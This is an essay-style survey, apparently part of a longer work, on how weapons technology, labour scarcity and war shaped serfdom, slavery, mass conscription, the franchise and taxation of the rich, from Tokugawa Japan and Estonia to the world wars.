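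Farmers kept or later acquired many guns despite the sword hunt. They used them to drive boar and deer from their crops, and lords registered and licensed the weapons. In 1637 rebels at Shimabara in western Japan, many of them Christian farmers led by former samurai, held a castle for months against an army of more than 100,000 before the shogun's forces killed nearly all of them. Later protesters seldom used guns, even where villages had plenty. Tokugawa rule therefore depended less on a shortage of weapons than on farmers' lack of military organisation and the prospect of overwhelming force.

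Several conditions helped Japan's rulers reverse the spread of arms. While the lords were still fighting one another, any lord who disarmed his farmers risked having fewer soldiers than his rivals. Hideyoshi had overcome most of his rivals by 1588 and defeated the last major one in 1590, so he had less need to compete for peasant soldiers. He still used guns in war, sending large numbers of gunners to invade Korea in 1592. After that war ended in 1598, Japan faced no serious foreign threat for more than two centuries. Its rulers could also watch the main centres of gun-making, and guards on the roads to Edo, the shogun's capital, checked travellers for guns.

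We cannot tell from one country which of these conditions were necessary. But foreign danger seems to have mattered, because lords began recruiting commoners again after American warships arrived in 1853, and the government introduced conscription in 1873. For more than two hundred years before the warships came, Japan's rulers had little need to arm commoners and good reason to avoid it, even though cheap guns had made it possible.

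### Expensive cavalry without a hereditary nobility

The Mamluks, who ruled Egypt and Syria from 1250 to 1517, had some of the best cavalry in the medieval world but did not normally pass their position to their sons. Sultans and senior officers bought enslaved boys, at first mostly Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea and later Circassians from the Caucasus. They converted the boys to Islam, trained them for years to fight on horseback, and then freed them. A Mamluk's sons were born free and Muslim, and usually had to settle for less prestigious units or civilian careers. Officers lived on revenue from land assigned by the sultan, who could reassign it when they died or lost favour.

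Descendants of the sultan Qalawun held the throne for most of the century after 1279, but the army as a whole did not need a warrior nobility to produce its next generation. In the model's terms, families on the steppe bore the cost of raising the boys, and the sultan and his officers paid for their purchase and training. This worked only as long as slave traders could supply recruits and Egypt's farmers produced enough revenue to pay for them. Those farmers could rarely join the army, so military power stayed with a small group even though its members did not inherit it.

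## Scarce workers: freedom in some places, bondage in others

A mounted warrior lived on what farmers produced, so he lost income when farmers became scarce. The Black Death killed 40 per cent of Europe's population between 1347 and 1352, according to *Pandemics and Cities* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020), though some historians put the toll nearer 60 per cent. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (2022), by the same economists, describes how wages then rose, though the gains lasted only in some parts of Europe. Grain became cheaper because there were fewer people to eat it. Peters, in *Government Finance and Imposition of Serfdom after the Black Death*, reports that English wheat cost 49 per cent less in 1440–1490 than in 1300–1347. Landowners were paying more for labour and getting less for their crops.

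Nobles in both eastern and western Europe asked for laws to keep peasants from leaving, and several governments capped wages and restricted movement soon after the plague. In 1444 an official at Dirschau in Prussia reported that the local knights wanted a law forbidding any peasant to leave without a letter from his lord. In western Europe, such laws gradually lapsed, and so did serfdom, the legal system that tied peasants to a lord and obliged them to work for him or pay him dues. In Prussia, Poland, Bohemia and Russia, rulers made the laws stricter until most peasants could not leave at all. Historians call this the second serfdom.

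Russian peasants were still free in 1550, two centuries after the Black Death, but they had become serfs by about 1650. The plague therefore can't explain eastern serfdom by itself.

### Free land, free peasants and idle landowners

The best-known explanation of how a scarcity of workers leads to bondage comes from the economist Evsey Domar's *The Causes of Slavery* (1969, published 1970). Domar started with Russia. From the late fifteenth century, Moscow fought long wars that taxes could not fund, so it gave its soldiers land, much as the Franks had done. Russia had plenty of land, and its conquests kept adding more, but the soldiers needed peasants to work their estates. Peasants were leaving for better soil along the Volga or for better terms on the estates of great nobles.

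If anyone can have a good farm for nothing, nobody will work for a landlord for less than he could make on his own farm, and a landlord who pays that much has nothing left over. Legally owning all the land does not help landlords much, because they still compete for workers and drive wages up. They can live off their estates only if the government also stops peasants from moving. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can never all exist together, although any two can. The American North had free land and free farmers but no large class of idle landowners, while Russia had free land and idle landowners, and its peasants lost their freedom.

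An example with invented numbers shows what a landlord gains from bondage. A worker produces 10 units of grain a year and needs 4 to live, and guarding a worker who is not free to leave takes 2 units.

| | Land is free | Land is full |
|---|---|---|
| Wage of a free worker | 10 | 4.5 |
| Landlord's profit from hiring him | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 |
| Landlord's profit from a bound worker | 10 − 4 − 2 = 4 | 10 − 4 − 2 = 4 |

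When land is free, a hired worker must be paid everything he produces, so only bondage brings the landlord any profit. Once the land fills up and people have nowhere else to go, they will work for little more than they need to live. Hiring them becomes cheaper than guarding them when the wage falls below 6, the full cost of keeping a bound worker. In Domar's words, slaves in such a society "become free provided they stay poor". The freed worker gains very little, earning 4.5 instead of 4.

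The example assumes that free and bound workers produce the same amount. If bound workers produced only 8 because they had less reason to work hard, bondage would earn 2, and the landlord would switch to hiring at any wage below 8. Better technology can make slavery either more or less profitable, because an owner compares the extra output of free workers with the extra cost of their wages over a slave's upkeep. People often expect technical progress to end slavery by making willing workers more valuable. Domar pointed out that progress also tends to raise free workers' wages, while a slave's upkeep need not change.

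Domar acknowledged that free land does not produce serfdom unless a government is willing to enforce it, and that a government can impose serfdom where land is no longer free, as happened in Russian Ukraine in the eighteenth century. The late Roman Empire fits his theory well, since it tied farmers to the soil as its population fell, but he admitted that his hypothesis was "of little value" for England after the Black Death. He guessed that English landowners were divided, because those who had lost the most peasants wanted to attract peasants from other estates and so had no interest in a strict ban on movement. He also wondered whether landlords had turned to sheep, which need few workers, but exports of English wool fell by 27 per cent between 1350 and 1400.

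### Rulers who depended on their nobles

Peters tries to explain why some governments enforced serfdom and others did not, a question Domar left open. Nobles could not easily hold wages down by agreement, because each had empty land and could profit by secretly offering peasants a little more than his neighbours did. They needed a law, but the ruler had reasons to refuse one, since serfdom slowed economic growth and handed courts and policing to the nobles, his rivals.

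Peters argues that rulers agreed to serfdom when they had no other way to pay for war. Some could tax or borrow from rich towns, and others had income from colonies, trade or the Church. A ruler without such resources depended on his nobles for money and soldiers, and they could demand serfdom in return. Using data from the fourteenth to the eighteenth centuries, Peters finds that serfdom spread where rulers had few alternatives. Of the 92 serfdom laws in the data, 84 date from the sixteenth century or later, when Europe was at war in most years and armies were becoming much more expensive.

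This account explains the long delay after the plague better than labour scarcity does. It also fits the earlier history of eastern Europe, where workers were scarce long before 1347, yet lords attracted settlers from the west by offering them more freedom, including the right to move and to sell their property.

However, the theory is difficult to test because a rich town gave the king money and also gave runaway peasants somewhere to go. If serfdom was weaker near strong towns, either effect could explain it.

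### When scarcity leads to more force

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model in which scarcity can push in both directions. It begins with one employer and one worker. The employer first decides how much to spend on coercion, which could mean guards, weapons or influence over the local court. He then offers the worker a wage if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails. The worker may refuse and leave, but coercion makes leaving more painful. He accepts only if

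expected pay and punishment − cost of effort ≥ outside option − coercion

One more unit of coercion therefore lets the employer cut the wage for successful work by one unit. He pays that wage only when the work succeeds, so the saving depends on how often it does. If the worker succeeds half the time, an extra unit of coercion saves half a unit on average. If he works harder and succeeds nine times in ten, it saves 0.9. The employer keeps adding coercion until the last unit costs as much as it saves:

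cost of one more unit of coercion = probability of success

Force is therefore more useful to an employer who wants more effort. When the worker's output becomes more valuable, for example because the price of grain rises, the employer demands more effort and uses more force to get it.

In the model, a better outside option has the opposite effect, so an employer uses less force on a worker who has somewhere better to go. He must pay this worker more for each success, so he settles for less effort. Less effort means fewer successes to pay for, so he saves less by using force.

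A shortage of workers has two opposing effects on coercion. Fewer workers produce less, which raises the price of what they make and encourages coercion, as Domar expected. Workers can also earn more elsewhere, which discourages it. The result depends on whether the value of a worker's output rises more than what he could earn elsewhere. Suppose that successful work was worth 10 before a plague and the worker could have earned 4 in a town, a gap of 6. If the plague raises these figures to 13 and 5, the gap grows to 8 and employers use more coercion. If it raises them to 11 and 8, the gap shrinks to 3 and they use less.

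The outside option also depends on how other employers treat workers. A runaway serf might reach a free town, or he might end up with another lord who treats him just as badly. The more likely he is to end up with another such lord, the more one lord's violence helps the others by making escape less attractive.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that in western Europe, where there were many towns, the Black Death gave peasants much better alternatives to working for their lords. In the east, towns were fewer and weaker, and western buyers wanted eastern grain, so the value of farm work rose more than peasants' alternatives improved.

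Their account fits the sixteenth century better than the years just after the plague. In the model, demand for the crop stays the same when workers become scarce, but the plague killed people who ate grain as well as those who grew it. Rye in Königsberg, a Baltic port, was 53 per cent cheaper in 1508 than in 1399. Peters adds that the grain trade was older than serfdom in many areas, and that in others landlords sold most of their grain locally. Western demand may have made eastern serfdom harsher without starting it.

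Coercion can also arise in the model when workers are plentiful. If employers have to pay for guards and courts before they know how many workers they will have, a large population makes that investment more worthwhile. Acemoglu and Wolitzky mention this because earlier research by Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson found that European colonisers were more likely to set up coercive institutions in densely populated places, where Domar would have expected fewer.

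### Forced labour in Bohemia and Estonia

England and Russia differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to settle the question. Two studies instead compare villages or estates under the same laws.

*Was Domar Right?* (Klein and Ogilvie, 2017) uses a tax register that covered every village in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, in 1757. The average village had 13 to 14 households and owed its landlord 27 days of human labour a week, or about two days per household. Many serfs also had to bring oxen or horses. Villages with more land per household owed more forced labour. Towns offered serfs little escape, which supports Acemoglu and Wolitzky's suggestion that eastern towns were too weak to undermine serfdom.

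A later version by Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021), also called *Was Domar Right?*, deals more carefully with cause and effect. Something else, such as the kind of work a landlord needed, might have influenced both the amount of land and the amount of forced labour. The paper therefore uses 5,199 villages that also appear in a register of 1654, and predicts land per household in 1757 from land per household in 1654. It also allows for differences between estates.

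In villages with very little land per household, 10 per cent more land went with almost 4 per cent more human labour for the landlord. The effect was weaker where land was more plentiful, and disappeared in the 5 per cent of villages with the most. The effect was at least two and a half times as strong when the researchers also counted the work of animals. Klein and colleagues think this is because a landlord could easily see whether a serf had brought his oxen, but could less easily tell whether the serf was working hard. If so, forced labour depended on appropriability, just as taxes on grain did.

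The method assumes that no hidden influence on forced labour in 1757 began before 1654. That is a lot to assume, because Bohemian landlords had been increasing their demands since about 1500. The study also cannot explain why Bohemia had serfdom at all, because it compares only places where the law already let landlords keep people from leaving.

In *Contagious coercion*, Raster (2023) studies the sudden changes in population caused by three plagues that struck Estonia between 1601 and 1712. The last killed about 57 per cent of Estonia's people. A plague might kill everybody on one estate and nobody on the next. Within a county, deaths had no clear connection with soil, roads, farm animals or earlier labour demands, so luck largely determined which landlords ran short of workers. Written agreements recorded how many days of labour each household owed for its land. Raster measures the days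 owed per haken, a unit of about six hectares.

In 1732 the average was 27.5 days a week per haken. A household with a typical half-haken farm owed nearly 14 working days a week, which its members and farmhands had to share. Within a parish, estates that had lost more people demanded more days. For each additional standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between estates) of population loss, an estate's peasants owed about 2.2 more days. When Raster used recorded plague deaths to predict the population loss, the estimate rose to about 5.3 days, but its margin of error runs from almost zero to ten. The two earlier plagues had much smaller effects, about a quarter of a day and half a day.

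In Estonia, labour rents rose most after a plague on the estates that had lost the most tenants, although in a free market plentiful land and scarce tenants would be expected to lower rents. The landlords, who were mainly Germans, also controlled access to the towns and helped one another recover runaways. Raster finds that scarcity increased coercion more where peasants had fewer alternatives, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model predicts. After Estonia abolished serfdom in 1816–1819, people could move but still owed labour for their land. Those who moved went to estates that demanded, on average, 2.28 fewer days per haken.

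These studies are good evidence that scarce labour made serfdom harsher where the law already favoured landlords. Neither covers a place where serfdom disappeared, so the theory's other claim, that better alternatives freed peasants, rests mostly on the broad contrast between east and west. Employers in western Europe also kept some legal power over workers. In nineteenth-century Britain they could prosecute workers who broke their contracts, and Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found that they did so more often when demand for labour rose.

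### The cotton gin and American slavery

The cotton gin saved labour, but it made slavery in the American South more profitable. The type of cotton that grew well inland had short fibres that clung to sticky green seeds, and cleaning a pound by hand could take a whole day. The gin, which Eli Whitney patented in 1794, used wire teeth to pull the fibres through slots too narrow for the seeds. Even a small gin could clean about fifty pounds a day.

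Cheap cleaning made it worthwhile to grow far more cotton, but the crop still had to be planted, weeded and picked by hand, so planters wanted more field workers. Picking machines, which would have reduced that need, did not come into wide use until the mid-twentieth century. American production rose from about 3,000 bales in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860, while the enslaved population grew from about 700,000 to nearly 4 million. Congress banned the import of slaves from 1808, so almost all of this growth came from births. Slaveholders and traders moved roughly a million enslaved people from older states such as Virginia to the new cotton lands further south and west.

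Domar thought the South fitted his theory with "embarrassing simplicity", because it had plenty of fertile land and few people to work it. He found it harder to explain why northern farmers, who also had plenty of land, used so few slaves.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model helps explain why the gin made matters worse for enslaved people. In the model, workers who produce something more valuable suffer more coercion, because their effort is worth more to their owners. For the same reason, the model implies that a trade in slaves harms them even if they would have been enslaved anyway, since it moves them to the owners who can profit most from their work. Free workers usually gain when they move to a more productive employer, but enslaved workers could not bargain, and slave patrols and laws on the return of runaways left very few of them with any alternative.

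The growth figures do not show how much of this the gin caused. Spinning machines in Britain created much of the demand for cotton, and the gin would have mattered far less without them. The historian Angela Lakwete has shown that Whitney's gin was one of several designs and that Americans already used roller gins, which worked well on the long-fibred cotton of the coast. Slavery was also growing before 1794. The number of slaves in Virginia was still rising, although northern states had begun to abolish slavery and some people hoped it would die out as tobacco became less profitable. In Cuba and Brazil, slavery expanded in the nineteenth century on sugar and coffee plantations, which did not use cotton gins.

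Economists and historians also disagree about how planters got so much more cotton out of each worker. Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode collected records from 142 plantations and found that the amount a slave picked in a day rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862. They attribute most of the increase to new varieties of cotton that were easier to pick. The historian Edward Baptist attributes it to a system of rising quotas that overseers enforced with the whip. Olmstead and Rhode have the stronger evidence on the causes, because picking rates rose most where the new varieties did best. But the violence remains important, since better plants made each hour of picking more valuable, which in the model gives an owner more reason to use force.

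Cotton could be grown without slavery. White farmers without slaves grew it before the Civil War, and by 1880 the South was producing more than it had in 1860, much of it on small plots farmed by tenants and sharecroppers. The cotton gin raised the value of field work, and the law allowed slaveholders to take most of the gain.

### Guns and slave raiding in West Africa

European and American ships carried away about 12.5 million Africans as slaves, roughly half of them in the eighteenth century. The historian Joseph Inikori estimated that West Africa imported between 283,000 and 394,000 muskets a year from 1750 to 1807. Many historians have suspected that each trade increased the other. Raiders with guns could capture more people, whom they sold for more guns and powder. Their neighbours then needed guns to defend themselves, and European traders on much of the coast wanted captives in exchange.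 Every community might have been safer if nobody had bought guns, but it was dangerous to be the only one without them.

The economic historian Warren Whatley tested this idea in 2018 with yearly figures for Britain's trade with Africa in the eighteenth century. He used gunpowder instead of guns because people who keep shooting have to keep buying powder. When gunpowder imports rose above their usual relationship with slave exports, more slave exports followed, and these in turn brought in more gunpowder for another two years. He repeated the test with 17 harmless imports, and they did not reproduce the result, which makes a general boom in trade a less likely explanation.

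Slave traders may also have ordered more powder because they expected more captives. Whatley therefore looked at changes in gunpowder imports caused by spare capacity in the British gunpowder industry, which did not depend on African demand, and again found that more powder led to more slaves. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because gunpowder makers probably had the most spare capacity when Britain was at peace, and peace also made it safer for slave ships to sail.

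Other historians doubt that guns were so important. John Thornton argues that African states often fought for their own political reasons and would have taken prisoners in any case. Cavalry remained important in the open north, and large numbers of captives were leaving some parts of the coast before muskets were common there. Europeans sold more cloth than anything else, including weapons. People also used guns to hunt and to protect crops, and some captives came from kidnappings or court sentences instead of wars. Whatley's figures cover only British trade and cannot show who used the gunpowder. They support the claim that guns enlarged the slave trade, but not that guns created it.

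Muskets were fairly cheap and easy to use, and in line with Orwell's rule they sometimes helped ordinary people to resist. But they came by sea, so rulers who controlled a port could decide who received them. The kingdom of Dahomey, whose army relied heavily on muskets, conquered the slave port of Whydah in 1727 and then tightly controlled its trade. Small communities that wanted to stay independent often had to take part in the slave trade themselves. The Balanta, who lived without kings in what is now Guinea-Bissau, needed imported iron for weapons and farm tools, and they raided their neighbours for captives to exchange for it.

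## Muskets, rifles and mass armies

In Europe, where states made their own firearms instead of buying them from overseas, gunpowder had two opposite effects. Cannon were expensive and helped kings subdue nobles and towns. Muskets and later rifles were cheap enough to hand out to ordinary men, and by 1918 France had about 16 per cent of its population under arms. It is less clear whether guns gave those men a say in government.

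### Cannon, castles and kings

Before cannon, high stone walls kept out most armies, so a lord in his castle or a walled town could refuse a king's orders. According to Quillette's *Europe's Big Bang* (2021), local warlords used castles to resist royal governments until artillery put an end to it.

Mangini and Petroff (2022), in *Conflict Technology as a Catalyst of State Formation*, explain that medieval walls failed against cannon because they were tall and thin. Height kept soldiers out, and builders saw extra thickness as a waste of stone. Charles VII of France used cannon to retake towns from the English in the 1430s and 1440s, and Ottoman guns breached the walls of Constantinople in 1453. In about 1525, Italian engineers settled on a low, thick wall from which defenders could fire their own guns. This design worked very well, but most towns could not afford it. Siena built one of these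 walls in 1553 when Florence threatened the city, and then could not afford enough soldiers to defend it.

A large state could share out the cost by fortifying its border towns and making the inland towns they shielded help pay. Independent towns found this hard to arrange because each inland town hoped the others would pay. Mangini and Petroff test the idea with records of fortifications in more than 6,000 European towns. Older defences were spread fairly evenly across each territory, while walls that could resist cannon clustered near borders. Before gunpowder, towns near limestone were also more likely to build walls, because building cost them less. That link later disappeared, which suggests states were paying and chose the sites for strategic reasons. But states that had grown for some other reason would also have fortified their borders.

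*The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016), which covers every European state between 1100 and 1790, disputes the idea that new weapons favoured large states. The average state more than doubled in area between 1400 and 1790, but a few very large states account for the increase. The median state shrank from about 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790. Small states were more likely to survive than large ones, and this did not change as artillery spread. Rich towns could buy cannon and hire soldiers. Venice, for example, had 60 per cent more revenue than France in the fifteenth century.

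These figures seriously weaken any claim that gunpowder eliminated small states. They are less relevant to the power of kings over their own nobles, because the median counts a tiny German principality and the kingdom of France as one state each. Gennaioli and Voth's model in *State Capacity and Military Conflict* could reconcile the two findings. In it, the effect of war on a state depends on how important money is for winning and on how divided the country was to begin with. Cannon could therefore have strengthened the French crown while leaving Germany divided.

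### Muskets and larger armies

Muskets were easy to use but slow to load and inaccurate, so commanders wanted hundreds of men firing together. The men needed pay, powder and bread, so governments hired more officials to collect taxes. In 1610, Henry IV of France planned a campaign with 55,000 troops, while his grandson Louis XIV needed nearly 400,000 in the 1690s.

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, compared the army sizes and populations of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. The averages for years of war are:

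| Century | Average army | Military participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Armies grew fivefold between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, but the share of the population that served did not rise. The comparison is rough because the list of great powers changed and the early figures include foreign soldiers, who make Sweden's ratio of 19 per cent in 1632 far too high. Even so, European armies used muskets for more than two centuries without recruiting a larger share of the population, which counts against Orwell's view that the musket was a democratic weapon.

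The men who served were in a poor position to ask for rights. Recruiters looked for people desperate enough to accept very low pay, and officers kept them in the ranks with harsh punishments. About half of the Dutch army was foreign, as were more than four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command in several battles late in the Thirty Years' War.

Taxpayers had a stronger position than soldiers, at least in some countries. Onorato and colleagues find some evidence that states whose assemblies controlled taxes or spending raised larger armies. This fits Hariri and Wingender's account, in which rulers granted representation to raise money for musketeers. But French kings built the largest army in western Europe without calling the national assembly, the Estates-General, which did not meet between 1614 and 1789.

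### The draft of 1793 and the factory-made rifle

In August 1793, with foreign armies invading, France's revolutionary government announced the *levée en masse*, a call-up of the whole nation. Unmarried men aged 18 to 25 had to go first, and the rich had few ways to avoid serving. By 1794 the army had about 732,000 men, twice its previous peak in 1747.

Many historians treat the French draft of 1793 as the birth of the mass army, though the army was small by later standards. It took 2.7 per cent of the population in 1794 and 1.7 per cent the next year. Napoleon returned to an older form of conscription in which a wealthy man could pay a substitute. His army peaked in 1812 at 800,000, again 2.7 per cent of the population. The French army of 1918 was 6.6 times as large. HistoryNet calls the draft of 1793 "incomplete and temporary", but argues that its idea of public service made later mass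 armies possible, once governments had learned to run schools, railways and postal services.

Governments also needed far more weapons than gunsmiths could make by hand. In the first half of the nineteenth century, American armouries developed machines that cut each part so precisely that it would fit any gun of the same model. The Springfield Armory in Massachusetts made about 10,000 rifles in 1860 and more than 250,000 in 1864. European governments bought similar machinery, and by 1914 they had stockpiled millions of rifles.

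In the United States, factories also sold guns to private buyers, as Quigley emphasised. In most of Europe, the army issued each conscript a rifle and took it back when he went home, although Swiss militiamen kept theirs. Cheap rifles therefore made it easier for a state to arm its citizens for military service without giving them weapons to keep.

### Railways and the size of armies

An army in Napoleon's time had to feed itself largely from the country it marched through, so it had to keep moving or starve. Railways could bring food, ammunition and fresh troops from hundreds of kilometres away. France was the first to use them on a large scale in war, in Italy in 1859. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Onorato and colleagues argue that railways made the mass army possible, and that missiles and other long-range precision weapons later made it unnecessary.

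They tested three possible turning points in 443 cases, each of them one great power in one year of war:

army size = the country's own level + *a* (after 1789) + *b* (after 1859) + *c* (after 1970)

The method gives each country its own baseline level, so it compares each country only with itself. The estimate for *a*, the effect of the French Revolution, is −24,000 soldiers, but the margin of error is wide enough to include no change. After 1859, armies were about 2.03 million soldiers larger and the participation ratio was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, when modern cruise missiles became available, armies were about 1.17 million soldiers smaller and the ratio was 2.0 points lower.

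Many things changed after 1859, so the researchers added the length of each country's railways to their analysis. An extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers, or 32,000 to 35,000 after allowing for population, income, literacy and democracy. Accounting for track removed most of the unexplained rise in army size after 1859. Railways explain less of the rise in the participation ratio, since 1.2 of the 2.1 points remained.

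States that wanted large armies might have built railways to raise them. Onorato and colleagues reply that governments expecting war tended to take over existing lines rather than build more track. They also compare Britain's army with its navy, which had no use for trains in battle. Between 1813 and 1917, the navy grew by a little over 150 per cent and the army by 1,231 per cent. This comparison is weaker evidence, because Britain's main effort in 1917 was a land war in France.

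The telegraph and rifles that loaded from the rear spread at about the same time as railways, so their effects are hard to separate. The average participation ratio in nineteenth-century wars was still only 1.7 per cent, and most of the increase came with the two world wars. When the researchers exclude both, the link between railways and army size generally holds, but the link between cruise missiles and smaller armies disappears. In the full data, nuclear weapons give similar results to cruise missiles, so we cannot tell which mattered more. The case that railways enabled mass armies is therefore much stronger than the case that precise weapons ended them.

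Cheap guns were probably necessary for the mass army, because no state could have given five million men a warhorse and a coat of mail. But they were not enough, because a government had a use for millions of men only once it could also transport, feed and command them. Any bargaining power that service gave ordinary men depended on railways, telegraphs and arms factories that they did not control.

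### Service in exchange for the vote

Several states had drafted men before the French Revolution, but they usually let people with property avoid service. Railways were associated in particular with the spread of universal conscription, which rich men could not buy their way out of. A state that demanded the same service from everyone found it harder to justify letting only some vote.

Ticchi and Vindigni, whose model treats the vote as a promise that soldiers can trust, point out that many extensions of the franchise came during or just after major wars. The statistics partly support them. Between 1817 and 2000, countries in which some men still lacked the vote extended it to new classes of men 47 times. In a country without conscription, the estimated chance of such an extension in a given year was about 1.5 per cent. With conscription, it was 2.3 per cent in peacetime and 11.9 per cent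 in wartime.

Conscription did not make reforms that gave the vote only to women more likely. Armies did not draft women, so this is consistent with the vote being a reward for service. Conscription also did not make a full transition to democracy more likely just after a war, when armed men were coming home and a revolt would have been most dangerous. Both results favour recruitment over fear of soldiers as the reason for wider voting. But there were only 47 extensions of the vote, and few happened in wartime, so the 11.9 per cent figure is based on a small number of cases.

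Britain is a clear example. About two in five men had no vote in 1914, and conscription began in 1916. The Representation of the People Act of 1918 gave the vote to all men over 21, and to men of 19 or 20 who had served in the war. It took the vote away from most conscientious objectors for five years. The Act also gave the vote to women over 30 who met a property qualification, partly in recognition of their war work, although many of the women in munitions factories were too young to benefit. Italy had linked the vote to military service even more explicitly in 1912, when it enfranchised illiterate men who were over 30 or had done their military service.

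Elsewhere, soldiers waited much longer. The conscription dates below come from Onorato and colleagues:

| Country | Universal conscription | Vote for nearly all men | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1916 | 1918 | 2 years |
| Italy | 1907 | 1912 | 5 years |
| Austria | 1868 | 1907 | 39 years |
| Russia | 1874 | 1917 | 43 years |
| Japan | 1873 | 1925 | 52 years |
| Prussia/Germany | 1813 | 1871 | 58 years |
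| France | 1905 | 1848 | Vote came 57 years earlier |

Political rights granted after half a century are hard to describe as a reward for military service. Governments could also deny those rights to some soldiers. More than a million Black Americans served in the Second World War, but southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting until the 1960s.

Rulers had other ways to make conscripts willing to fight. Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017) quotes a paper by Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni, who argue that elites with conscript armies provided public services, took less for themselves and taught people to think of themselves as one nation. Onorato and colleagues find some support for this. Literacy, their rough measure of nationalism, was associated with larger armies only where there were extensive railways. They also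 find that democratic great powers sent about 1.3 per cent more of their population to war than undemocratic ones, so voting rights may also have helped states raise soldiers.

### Taxing the rich in wartime

A conscript risks his life, while a rich man too old to fight may profit from war contracts. Scheve and Stasavage (2010), in *The Conscription of Wealth*, argue that this contrast led people to demand higher taxes on the wealthy so that both groups would share the burden. The slogan "conscription of wealth" meant that a state that forced young men to fight should also take money from the rich.

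According to The New Rambler's *Taxation as Compensation*, the First World War pushed the top rate of income tax in the advanced economies that mobilised from 4 per cent in 1913 to 63 per cent. Cato Institute's *Taxing the Rich* reports that, across 20 democracies since 1800, mass mobilisation predicted rises in the top rate better than democratisation did.

Inheritance taxes show the same pattern over two centuries. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) compared changes in rates in countries that mobilised or widened the franchise with changes over the same years in countries that did not. They found strong evidence that mass mobilisation raised taxes on inherited wealth and little evidence that a wider franchise did. Juliana Londoño Vélez likewise found that top income tax rates rose substantially after wars in which more than 2 per cent of the population served,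 as reported in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015).

If a wider franchise did little by itself to raise taxes on the rich, as these results suggest, then the vote was a much weaker guarantee of redistribution than Ticchi and Vindigni assume. It may still have been valuable for other reasons, such as protection from arbitrary treatment.

Governments considered the need for reconstruction as well as fairness when they set wartime taxes. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* finds some evidence from 20 developed economies that taxes on the rich rose much less where war had destroyed a lot of capital. Politicians there wanted investors to rebuild factories and houses. In West Germany, the need to rebuild weakened the case for taxing wealth on behalf of soldiers who had made enormous sacrifices.

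### Did the world wars make people more equal?

The historian Walter Scheidel argues that mass-mobilisation warfare was one of the few forces in history to reduce inequality sharply. In VoxEU's *Inequality*, he reports that the richest 1 per cent of households in a dozen countries that fought in the Second World War lost, on average, almost a third of their pre-war share of income. A share of 18 per cent, for example, would have fallen to about 12 per cent. The share fell by a quarter in the United States, a third in Britain, half in France and two-thirds in Japan, but by only 6 per cent in New Zealand.

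The timing suggests that the war itself mattered. In France, 92 per cent of the fall between 1938 and the early 1980s had happened by 1945. In the United States, more than half of the fall between 1940 and the 1970s came before 1945. In seven countries affected by war, the richest 1 per cent's share of wealth also dropped by about a third on average between 1914 and 1945.

Scheidel gives several reasons why inequality fell. Governments taxed high incomes heavily and controlled rents, prices and dividends. Workers were scarce, and unions grew. Bombing, inflation and the loss of foreign assets destroyed fortunes. Japan lost a quarter of its housing and 80 per cent of its merchant ships. After the war, high taxes and strong unions kept inequality low for decades.

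Only some of these causes involve the bargaining power of soldiers. Germany defeated France in June 1940, and most of the French army then went home or into prison camps. Occupation, inflation and destruction must explain much of the large fall in top incomes in France by 1945. Top income shares also fell in neutral countries, including Ireland, Portugal and Switzerland, which shows that disrupted trade and investment could reduce inequality even in countries that did not fight.

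Waldenström (2025), in *Position Paper on Wealth inequality and inheritance taxation*, argues that the long decline in wealth inequality came mainly from ordinary people acquiring homes and pensions, and less from war. In western Europe, the richest 1 per cent owned more than half of all private wealth in the early twentieth century and about 20 per cent by the 1970s. Sweden and Spain had no battlefields in either world war, but followed much the same path as France, Germany and Britain. Homeownership rose from about 20–30 per cent of households in 1900 to 50–70 per cent late in the century. Between 1910 and 1980, he finds, the rich did not become poorer overall, but everyone else's wealth grew faster.

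This is good evidence that the wars were not the only cause, but the comparison countries are imperfect. Spain had a destructive civil war in the 1930s, and neutral Sweden called up a large conscript army during the Second World War. Rich people's wealth did not fall over seventy years, but that does not settle the matter, because without wars and high taxes it might have grown as fast as the economy. Scheidel's strongest evidence concerns incomes in the war years, while Waldenström explains the distribution of wealth over a century.

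A reviewer in Inference objects that war made people more equal by making the rich poorer, without necessarily helping the poor. He adds that Greek cities kept farms roughly equal in peacetime by limiting their size and making the rich pay for religious ceremonies. But the evidence for those cities is much thinner, and van Wees's work on the hoplites suggests the cities were less equal than the reviewer believes.

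### Conscripts and samurai in Japan

Japan is a good test of these ideas because it introduced universal conscription long before it fought a total war. Its new government, which had overthrown the shogun in 1868, wanted an army that could resist the Western powers. The conscription law of 1873 made men of all classes liable for service at the age of 20, which ended the samurai's hereditary claim to be the country's warriors. Heads of households, their heirs and men who could pay 270 yen were exempt at first, so most recruits came from poorer farming families. Many villagers rioted against the law.

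Once the government had another army, it no longer needed to pay the samurai, whose stipends took roughly a third of its revenue. In 1876 it banned samurai from wearing swords in public and replaced their stipends with government bonds, which were worth much less to most recipients. The next year, Saigō Takamori, a hero of the revolution of 1868, led a samurai rebellion in the south-west. Conscripts did much of the fighting that defeated him, though the government also recruited former samurai as police and reinforcements.

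Conscription therefore helped to end a caste-like order that had lasted for more than two and a half centuries, as did the need to save money. The government imposed the reforms without bargaining with commoners. Many of the men who carried them out were former samurai, and former samurai continued to dominate the government and the army.

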